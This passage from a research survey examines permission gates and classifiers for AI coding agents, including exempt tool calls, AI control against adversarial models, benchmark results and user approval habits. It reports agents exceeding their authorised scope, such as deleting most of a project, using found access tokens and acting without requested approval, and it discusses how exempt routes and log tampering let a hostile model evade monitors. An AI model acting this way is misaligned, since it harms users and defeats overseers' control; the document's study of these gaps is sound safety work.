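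Checks also take time, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for exempting project edits from its classifier. Deterministic checks are much faster than asking a model. Tallam's policy engine reaches a decision in a few microseconds, although he hasn't tested it with a live agent. Hempel and colleagues' monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Bhattarai and Vu aim for less than 50 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond. Delay is therefore mainly a reason not to send every call to a classifier or a person, and gives little reason to exempt calls from simple rules.

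The necessity claim is convincing for guarantees about effects that someone can specify exactly, such as writes outside a folder. It doesn't tell us how to decide what a user meant. In the cluster example, a deterministic rule can stop the agent from cancelling other people's jobs, but if the user has several idle jobs, someone still has to judge which one "my stale job" refers to. Hempel and colleagues limit the harm from a wrong judgement by letting the model decide only what the written policy leaves open.

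### Oversight of a model that may resist it

An AI control protocol is a form of oversight designed to work even if the model is working against its overseers.

Anderson wrote that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls "are there to contain accidents or errors" rather than deliberate attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that features for preventing mistakes can be useful, but thought it wrong to claim that they provide security. Current harnesses exempt calls largely on the assumption of a benign environment. Anthropic, for example, tuned its classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

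Partial coverage is useful against mistakes. If a gate examines nine in ten risky calls in ordinary work, and mistakes are spread evenly among the risky calls, it has a chance to stop about nine in ten mistakes. That rate is a poor guide to how well the gate would stop a model working against its overseers, because the model chooses which calls to make. A single exempt route to the forbidden effect removes the guarantee, even if ordinary work rarely uses that route.

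The condition for a sound exemption still applies because it covers every possible sequence of exempt calls, whatever the model's reasons for making them. A control protocol can therefore leave some calls unexamined, such as file reads in a sandbox with no network access. The justification has to rest on what the calls can do, and a tool author's label or a record of harmless use is not enough.

The protocol also has to meet Anderson's other two requirements. First, the agent must not be able to change the gate's settings, the classifier's instructions or the records that reviewers rely on. Second, someone must be able to verify the parts that provide the guarantee, which is a reason to keep large language models out of them.

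Hempel and colleagues separate two goals, confinement and authorisation. Confinement means that every effect must pass the monitor before it leaves the agent's environment. Authorisation means that the monitor releases only the right effects. If the isolation holds, confinement works even against a fully adversarial agent. Their authorisation method offers no such assurance, partly because it assumes that the agent doesn't disguise where data came from. A protocol that depends on tracing the source of data may therefore work well with a careless model but fail with a hostile one.

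Reviewers can also examine actions afterwards instead of delaying each one. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss this as compromise recording, in which a system reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. They note that computer systems rarely use it, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records of it. In a control protocol, later review is reasonable for reversible actions if the agent can't alter the log, but it can't protect a secret that has already left the machine.

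If a model can act on real systems during training, the monitor has to cover training too. Any action the monitor doesn't examine in a training run must meet the same condition for a sound exemption.

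## Controlled tests of gates that exempt some tools

Complete mediation shows when an exemption could allow harm, but to measure how often it does, researchers have to decide beforehand which actions are unsafe and then count the ones that run. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of this kind on Claude Code's auto mode. It counts the actions that reached the classifier separately from those that skipped it, so the results show how much of the gate's failure came from the exemption.

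### The AmPermBench experiment

Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests that an engineer might give an agent while looking after running software. They fall into four families: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting files left over from experiments, and deleting old Git branches. The user's goal is always clear, but the request leaves some doubt about what the agent may touch. The requests vary in three ways:

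- how specific the wording is (four levels)
- the blast radius, meaning how much the action could affect (four levels)
- the level of risk, for example whether a job runs on a development system or a live production system (two levels)

An answer key, called the oracle, lists which targets the agent may change for each request and which it must leave alone. For one request about jobs, the agent may cancel only a single job with ticket number 4812. It must leave four other jobs running, including a shared one and another that also has ticket number 4812. In the job and file tasks, the key stays the same however vague the wording is, so a vague request authorises no more than a precise one, and the agent and the gate have to infer the limits.

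Ji and colleagues ran each request once, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and stand-ins for the real command-line programs. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and a second model, Claude Opus, judged each one against the answer key. The researchers checked its judgments against independent human labels for 50 actions. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Reversing all six disputed labels would have changed the main result by less than 1.5 percentage points.

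| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Exempt file edits (93) | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| All actions (253) | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Overall, the gate allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). All 51 unsafe file edits ran because Claude Code exempts edits inside the project from the classifier.

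The test environment kept its state in project files, so editing a file could have the same effect as running a command. When agents couldn't find the command they expected, they often edited the files instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agents were completing an ordinary request another way, not trying to evade the gate. Agents made this substitution most in the file-deletion tasks, where the gate allowed 92.9% of unsafe actions. In the job-cancellation tasks, agents found the intended command more often, so more of their actions reached the classifier, and the gate allowed 53.1%.

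Some real projects also store important state in files. With infrastructure as code, for example, files in a repository describe the servers a company should be running. But an edit to one of these files usually takes effect only when another program applies the file, so a later check could still stop it. In AmPermBench, editing a file changed the state directly, so the benchmark probably overstates the harm from exempting edits in projects that have such a check.

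Auto mode also made little difference to safe task success, which rose from 29.7% to 32.8% (from 38 tasks to 42). Each request was run only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

Ji and colleagues caution against applying their rates to ordinary use. They tested one agent model on synthetic tasks, using auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, though Claude Code still exempts most edits inside the project.

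### How much of the failure came from the exemption

The calculation below illustrates what might have happened if Claude Code had sent the 93 exempt edits to the classifier too. Ji and colleagues did not measure this. The calculation assumes that the classifier would have made mistakes on the edits at the same rates as on the actions it did review, and that the agents would have taken the same actions.

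- The classifier would have allowed 70.3% of the 51 unsafe edits, or about 36, and blocked the other 15. Total misses would fall from 115 to about 100 out of 142, or from 81.0% to about 70%.
- It would have blocked 31.9% of the 42 safe edits, or about 13. Total wrongful blocks would rise from 22 to about 35 out of 111, or from 19.8% to about 32%.

Closing the gap would therefore have stopped about 15 unsafe actions at the cost of about 13 safe ones.

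Even with a perfect classifier, the gate would have missed the 51 unsafe edits, or 36% of all unsafe actions, because edits were exempt. On these tasks, though, improving the classifier would have prevented more misses than extending the gate to cover edits.

The assumption of equal error rates could be wrong in either direction. An edit to a file of job records might help the classifier by including the owner's name, which a cancellation command usually lacks. But the classifier might treat an edit inside the project as routine. The agents might also have acted differently after a block. In the restart tasks, agents retried blocked commands individually, which increased the number of both actions and wrongful blocks.

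The classifier also blocked safe and unsafe actions at similar rates. It blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). On this workload, a block was therefore almost no evidence that the agent had chosen an unauthorised target. Extending such a check to more actions would do little more than block three in ten of them at random.

The classifier responded to scale and risk. It rarely stopped an agent from deleting one branch that the user hadn't authorised, but it was more likely to block commands that deleted several at once. In the higher-risk version of the tasks, the gate blocked 34.8% of safe actions, up from 9.2%, yet still allowed 74.7% of unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues conclude that the classifier judges how sweeping an action looks, not whether the user authorised each target. To check authorisation, it would need information about the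 environment, which Anthropic deliberately withholds. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of denying them outright.

### Poor judgement or missing rules

Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, which agrees with the comparison from the April data.

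Claude Code's 54% seems better than the 70.3% in April, but the sample is small and the agent and classifier models had both changed. The checker's decisions also vary between attempts. When Yang and colleagues sent it the same 24 actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Most of the out-of-scope actions, as noted earlier, broke unstated rules. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, such as files in the development area that belong to a particular person and a particular piece of software. They then asked the checkers about the same recorded actions again:

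| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers had not simply become stricter. Much of the failure on AmPermBench therefore comes from asking checkers to enforce limits they were not given.

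A checker needs both the rule and enough information to identify which objects the rule covers. Yang and colleagues also tested nine models with a common checking procedure. When an agent cancelled a job by its number, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, even with the scope stated. The rate fell to 4% when the researchers added the earlier tool outputs, which could show who owned each job. Across all the tasks, adding the outputs without the rules left the miss rate at about 60%.

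Codex's checker sometimes approved actions that it had rated low on authorisation. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the action was small or reversible.

Clear limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that removing such a statement raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Vague requests were also a problem in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji and others, 2026), a later benchmark in which 55.8%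 to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

These improvements are close to a best case because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A real user may forget a restriction or not know that it matters.

Unlike the checkers' error rates, the final state of each task can help show whether file edits were still a gap, because it includes changes made by any route. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with something changed that should not have been.

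### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before releasing auto mode. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, and false negatives on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | Real calls (10,000): false positives | Real overeager actions (52): false negatives | Synthetic data leaks (1,000): false negatives |
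|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. These actions make up more than half of the misses on the overeager set. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

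Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than running with no checks, but arguably worse than a person who reviews every action carefully.

These results don't contradict AmPermBench. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from ordinary work, where most calls are easy to approve. AmPermBench counts only actions that change something, and its requests are deliberately ambiguous. The two tests also define an unsafe action differently. Anthropic's overeager set contains actions that a person denied or flagged, while AmPermBench counts any change to a target outside the answer key, even when the request didn't indicate the limit.

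The rates also have different denominators, because AmPermBench's 81.0% includes edits exempt from the classifier, while Anthropic's 17% is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through. Anthropic's figure is more comparable to AmPermBench's 70.3%, which covers only actions the classifier reviewed. Anthropic uses "full pipeline" to mean the classifier's two stages, not the whole gate.

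Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 real calls included exempt ones, such as file reads. If they did, the classifier wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the calls it reviews. If half were exempt, for instance, the 40 wrongful blocks would be out of 5,000 reviewed calls, or 0.8%. The 52 overeager actions probably include few exempt calls. Neither the 0.4% rate nor the result for the overeager actions therefore measures how much harm gets through the exemptions.

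A reviewing model's denial rate can be much lower when the denominator includes actions it never reviewed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model examined the other 720 and denied seven, about 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI publishes both approval rates, 99.1% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions.

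The same reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model may take actions inside the sandbox that the reviewer never receives.

### The Apollo Research retest

Anthropic later hired the safety company Apollo Research to look for weaknesses in the classifier. In a two-week pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and many other kinds of failure. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in.

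Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks together, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Because the attacks were unseen, this result is better evidence of a general improvement than a retest on the shared attacks would have been. It also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a checker needs facts about the target as well as a rule. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected the false positive rate, and it warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

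### How much privilege a gate leaves open

Counting successful attacks doesn't always show how much a gate helps, because the model may resist the attacks by itself. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions in outside text could make an agent do something harmful. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when the same models ran without the gate, so the test shows little about what auto mode added. The gate's effect is easier to detect when the model resists fewer attacks. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewing model.

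*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many unnecessary calls a gate would allow if an agent proposed them. The researchers started from 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark that covers banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Each task has a reference solution, which shows which calls the task needs. The researchers generated calls that the task doesn't need and recorded whether each gate would allow them.

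In one task, the user asks the agent to read a letter from a landlord and update the rent payment. The agent needs to change the amount of only one standing order, but the same tool can change the others. A gate that decides by tool name has to treat a change to any other standing order the same way as the rent update.

Sharma and colleagues weight unnecessary calls by harm. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or another person has a weight of 27. The leakage score is the total weight of the unnecessary calls that the gate allows, divided by the total weight of all the unnecessary calls it evaluates. Suppose a gate evaluates two unnecessary calls, a balance check (weight 1) and a payment to a stranger (weight 27). Its leakage is 1/28, or about 0.04, if it allows only the balance check, and 27/28, or about 0.96,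 if it allows only the payment.

The researchers generated 10,471 tests and ran them on five gates. Permission Assistant and auto mode have a model judge each call. Progent and AC4A have a model write a policy for the task, and Progent updates it as the task proceeds. CaMeL tracks where the data in a call came from. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. For comparison, it also includes two lists that Sharma and colleagues built from the reference solutions. Legitimate calls are those that the task needs or may reasonably make.

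| Gate | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused, on a shared subset | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tool names each task needs | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.30 | 1–3% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 29% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 0.10 | 13% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 32% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 5% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
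| List of exact calls each task needs | 0.002 | – | – | – |

Someone who knew the solution wrote the list of tool names separately for each task, so the test shows how a safe-tool list performs under favorable conditions. The list still left more than a third of the weighted privilege open. Adding the exact arguments brought leakage close to zero, but no real gate could know those arguments in advance.

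Auto mode leaked nearly as much as the list of names and about three times as much as the other four gates, whose leakage scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 across two deciding models. It also refused the fewest legitimate calls. This fits Anthropic's aim of blocking dangerous actions while avoiding interruptions, since a call can be unnecessary without being dangerous. But the leakage included more than harmless reads, since auto mode still scored 0.28 when the researchers tripled the weight of the most harmful calls.

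Low leakage didn't always mean fewer completed tasks. Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but Progent's completion rate was 37 percentage points higher. Part of Progent's advantage in precision came from updating the policy as the agent learned more. When Sharma and colleagues froze the policy at the start, Progent's leakage rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

The comparison with auto mode is less exact than it looks in the table. Auto mode can judge a call only after Claude Code's agent issues it, and the agent didn't issue them all, so auto mode's score covers about 3,150 of the 3,551 distinct calls. The researchers also presented each call without the earlier steps of the task. Claude Code is meant for programming, and most of the tasks are unlike it. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the rules that Sharma and colleagues used to generate the calls.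 Auto mode's higher score was stable across three runs, however, ranging from 0.30 to 0.31.

### Written rules and an enforced gate

Many teams put security rules in a file that the agent reads, such as CLAUDE.md, and may expect the file to enforce them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with a gate that the agent couldn't override. He published his hypotheses and analysis code before starting.

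Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects with their permission prompts turned off. Each project tempted the agent to cross one of four boundaries:

- use a service route that the documentation prohibits
- take a destructive shortcut
- follow an instruction planted in the material
- install an unfamiliar package that a file recommends

For each boundary, there were 15 runs with no rules file, 15 with a one-page file of security rules, and 15 with a neutral file of similar length. The gate was a simple filter in front of the service, without a language model. It covered the first three boundaries, which all involved requests to that service.

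Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 comparable runs with the neutral file and no gate, though the service refused them in three of those seven.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the rules file works. An error in Dhuri's script put the gate in front of the service at those three boundaries in all the runs with no file and all the runs with the rules file, so he could count attempts but couldn't see what would have happened without the gate. A difference of three attempts to two is also too small to mean anything with 15 runs of each kind, and his published plan required at least 20 runs before he drew a conclusion.

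One result suggests that the rules file had some influence. In all five runs on the destructive-shortcut projects without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In five runs with the file, which prohibited using such credentials, no found token reached the service. But in one of those runs, the agent tried to use an administrator's token, and the gate stopped it.

In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, the rules file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex applied one of the rules to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it. The scores of the other agents, including a fourth agent, Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The same sentence in a rules file can therefore affect agents differently, whereas the filter applied the same rule to all of them.

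The filter could block every forbidden request because Dhuri knew in advance exactly which requests to forbid. Many written rules are harder to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated classifier matched only 16.6% of the rules to a control that could enforce them, and human reviewers found that this figure was too high. The classifier tended to count a match when a rule mentioned a command or file that a permission could block, even if the permission couldn't express the whole condition. For example, a rule against committing secrets depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect.

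## What users approve, and which rules they write

Users approve nearly every call that a gate refers to them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post on auto mode put the figure at 93%. Neither post gives the period or group of users its figure covers, so the difference may not be a trend.

Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it thinks a rate this high means that many users approve without reading. It also points out that users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they are willing to refuse. The comparison is suggestive, but people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach.

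The approval rate also covers only calls that raise a prompt. It leaves out calls that the vendor's lists or the user's own rules exempt, and users' rules now exempt many calls.

### Exemptions that no vendor decided on

Anthropic says that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had hand-written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is almost as broad.

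Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of active users have a very broad one. Anthropic says the share is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

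A user who allows every *python* command to stop the prompts for test runs also exempts, outside auto mode, any Python program the agent has just written. Nobody at Anthropic judged such programs to be safe, and the user was probably thinking only of the tests. Much more is now exempt on that computer than Anthropic's documentation lists, so a company that relied on the documentation to work out what runs unreviewed on its programmers' machines would get the wrong answer.

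Users can also add exemptions without writing rules by hand. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used bypassPermissions, the mode that runs nearly everything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

When a user clicks "don't ask again", the harness determines how far the approval extends. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, reports that OpenCode's prompt shows one exact command, but "always allow" stores a broader pattern. OpenCode builds this pattern from a dictionary of about 130 entries, which a language model generated and the user has probably never read. A user who permanently approves one Git commit therefore also approves every later commit, whatever its options. The dictionary is meant to keep such an approval from covering every Git command.

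*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives a similar example from Codex. The agent proposed a short script that replaced a word in one file outside the project, and the approval prompt included an option to skip future prompts for *sed -i*, a command that edits files in place. The user had a reason to approve the change to that file, but the option applied to any edit made with *sed -i*.

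Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files or of ways they could do so. In 80 of the reports, users contributed to the problem by letting actions run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information about what the command would do. In one case, a user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

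These reports can't show how often user-made exemptions cause harm, because people rarely write about sessions where nothing went wrong. In the Cursor case, though, the exemption the user made for one task was still in force for the next, which is a common problem with stored approvals.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study of how well people catch dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also checked how auto mode's classifier handled the same dangerous commands.

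The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

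If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the two would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). For commands like these, a person checking the classifier's approvals would have stopped very few more.

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline would reflect which testers got that far.

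Anthropic ran this experiment to support its own product and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. Small design flaws can't explain a gap this large, but the result is narrower than it may seem.

The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The dangerous commands in the test were also obvious, whereas AmPermBench tested subtler overreach and the classifier missed most of it. Because the testers had nothing of their own to lose, they might have read less carefully than they would on their own computers, although the 97% approval rate in real use gives little reason to expect a big difference.

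The experiment provides no evidence about exempt calls, because it replaced the text of a prompt and so could only test calls that trigger one. Neither the 13.6% nor the 89% applies to a harmful call that skips both the user and the classifier. The two modes also exempt different calls. A user who switches from Manual mode to auto mode gets a better reviewer for shell commands but loses the prompt for most edits inside the project, and the experiment measured only the first change.

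Anthropic's other comparison looked at whole sessions, so it could in principle include harm from exempt calls. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

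However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use. Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What practitioners say about their own approvals

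Independent researchers have mostly had to ask people what they do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents are probably overrepresented.

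Of the 107 respondents, 98.1% said they were more likely to grant read-only permission than other kinds. This is the strongest evidence that harnesses' most common exemption matches what users want. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. At least 64 people must have both favored read-only permission and ruled out access to sensitive data, so for most respondents "read-only" can't have meant permission to read everything. They seem to have had in mind reads that reveal nothing important, but a harness that exempts reads by tool name doesn't distinguish those from other reads.

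Fewer than half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." About three-quarters said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Because these are self-reports, respondents probably described themselves as more careful than they are.

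*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 coding agent users, conducted in August and September 2026. Most respondents lived in the United States, and Claude Code was the agent they used most. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). This is a problem for a gate that exempts reads on the grounds that a later check will stop data from leaving, because people check outgoing calls least.

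Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers can examine code that is already written, but to judge a proposed action they have to predict its effects. Respondents who inspected diffs, which show a change line by line, were more careful about four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

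Of the respondents who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one time can't show what causes the gap, but people who run agents on more demanding work may both hear of more problems and have more approval prompts to answer.

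Wu and colleagues didn't ask about stored allow rules, so their figures don't show how many actions no longer triggered prompts. They also caution that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

Some users may be watching the agent instead of reading its prompts. More than half of Wu and colleagues' respondents follow the agent's output and step in when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study that found the same pattern in usage data. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users who watch the agent can also catch exempt calls, which don't trigger prompts. But watching is a weaker check on irreversible actions, because the user has to notice them before they finish. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65%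 stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### Rules written before the agent starts

If people stop reading prompts, they might do better to decide once, in advance, which actions to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

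One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote four standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Who decides | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared |
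|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

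Of the 140 rules participants wrote, only 10 exempted actions from approval ("allow"), while 114 required a prompt ("ask") and 16 blocked the action ("never"). Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when prompted. Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any legitimate action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Most of those 23 then approved the assistant's request to read their private messages.

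Yan can't say why this group approved so much. Selection may explain part of the high approval rate, since people who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, but it doesn't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Other reasons for caution are that participants had nothing real at stake and that the four categories were so broad that "ask" was often sensible. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. Yan's participants were also very different from the programmers in Anthropic's data, who wrote many "allow" rules. The programmers wrote their rules while working, usually to stop a recurring prompt, while Yan's participants had to decide before seeing any requests.

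In the second group, the model let eight actions run, all of which the tasks required, and referred all seven overreach actions to the user. This removed nearly half of the prompts, but participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than people who had to answer every prompt. Removing harmless prompts therefore didn't make people more careful with the rest, at least in a session of about eleven minutes, which gave them little time to get tired.

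### How much control the products offer

Whether users could write better rules depends partly on which rules the products let them express. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex.

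Twelve of the proposals were designed to reduce the work of writing a policy, 11 gave their policies a formal basis, and 12 enforced them deterministically or by asking the user. No proposal did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission they had already granted, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Leaving this out is a serious omission if users tend to grant permissions for one task and then forget them.

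The commercial agents did better at letting users change their settings, but users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a model that reviewed actions with little explanation. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval" and found that Claude sometimes went ahead without asking, for instance when it created a draft email. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke an existing session's access to a folder. Codex had a clear switch for its reviewing model, which was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

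Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and the products change quickly. Their finding about the chatbot still matters for exemptions because a user who chooses "Needs approval" will assume that the tool is gated and has no reason to look for calls that ran without a prompt.

### Fewer prompts, but which ones?

Most of these researchers agree that harnesses prompt users for approval too often. They disagree about how to handle the tool calls that would no longer trigger a prompt.

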